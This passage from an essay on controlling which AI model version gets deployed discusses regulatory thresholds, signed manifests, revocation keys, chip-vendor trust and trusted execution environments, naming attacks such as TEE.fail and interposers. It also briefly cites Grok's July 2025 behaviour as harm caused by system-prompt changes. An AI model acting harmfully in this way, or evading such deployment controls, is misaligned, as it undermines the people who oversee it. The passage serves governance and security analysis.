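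A regulator, unlike an auditor, can impose the same rule on every developer and punish those who evade it. But current rules are poorly suited to the task. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Ansari finds that this threshold and the comparable American and British ones attached no duty to running a model. Versions 1, 2 and 3 all come from the same pretraining run, so if safety training added only a little computation, such a threshold would treat all three alike.

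The AI Act also applies, with narrow exceptions, to models that a company uses only internally. That could cover version 1 on a test machine. But Ansari considers the duties for models in operation undeveloped, so it is unclear what a regulator could demand there.

Requiring a regulator to approve every release would also be impractical. A developer may change its system prompt several times a month, and the regulator would struggle to review each change in time. It would be more realistic to let the regulator bar a version, using a key that can revoke an approval but can't grant one.

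For the 800 GB model, it would be sensible to require two staff signatures on every manifest, plus the auditor's when the weights, adapters or filter change. The regulator could inspect the records and revoke approval. Staff could still change the system prompt without the auditor, and Grok's behaviour in July 2025 showed that instructions can also do damage. Requiring the auditor's signature for those changes too would be safer but would slow corrections.

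Version-binding also depends on trusting chip makers. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a vendor's root keys, or can certify new ones, can produce valid attestations for any measurement without owning a chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA could in principle make any machine look approved, as could a government with enough influence over them. She thinks depending only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable for an international treaty. That dependence is less of a problem for a company keeping its own old model out of service, because a chip maker has little to gain from deploying version 1.

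### How far developers should rely on TEEs

RAND's report on securing model weights recommends trusted execution environments (TEEs) for the most sensitive models, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic have produced a design based on that advice. They argue for TEEs mainly as a way to limit exposure of the weights, since anyone who controls the operating system on an ordinary server can read them from memory.

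Neither group has measured how many thefts or wrong deployments TEEs prevent, and it is hard to see how anyone could yet. The physical attacks offer some indirect evidence that TEEs help. TEE.fail and DDRop required both control of the host's software and physical access to the machine, whereas without a TEE, control of the software would have been enough. Fabricked and the Milan attack weaken this argument because both worked through software, although Fabricked has a fix and the Milan attack affects only one generation of chips.

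The auditors found that most of the serious faults in WhatsApp's service lay in the software and settings around the TEE, and Meta fixed most of them. These findings support testing every deployment thoroughly before relying on it, but they don't show that the approach fails, because the reviewers could identify the faults and check the repairs.

Governance researchers ask whether a TEE can convince someone who distrusts the machine's owner. Ansari finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of his 20 mechanisms, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state running the servers itself. Gloria Z is more hopeful, arguing that companies already have a commercial reason to build most of what an inspector would need, because they want to prove to customers that their data is private.

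Her main worry is that outsiders can't examine how the chips are designed and made. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are a start, but the factories and supply chains remain opaque. She also thinks interposer attacks would be fairly easy for a country that holds the servers and wants to cheat on a treaty.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they have different adversaries in mind. A developer that controls access to its own building mostly has to worry about mistakes, remote intruders and administrators who exceed their authority. For that developer, the evidence favours TEEs, and even an imperfect one stops a restored backup or mistaken alias from serving version 1 to users. A treaty inspector who must accept attestations from a rival state's data centre has much less reason to trust them today.

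RAND's two highest security levels fall between these cases. They are for developers who expect attacks by capable states, and a state could get someone with a $159 device next to a server for a few minutes. At those levels, a TEE needs guards at the door, a list of known chips and regular inspection of the machines.
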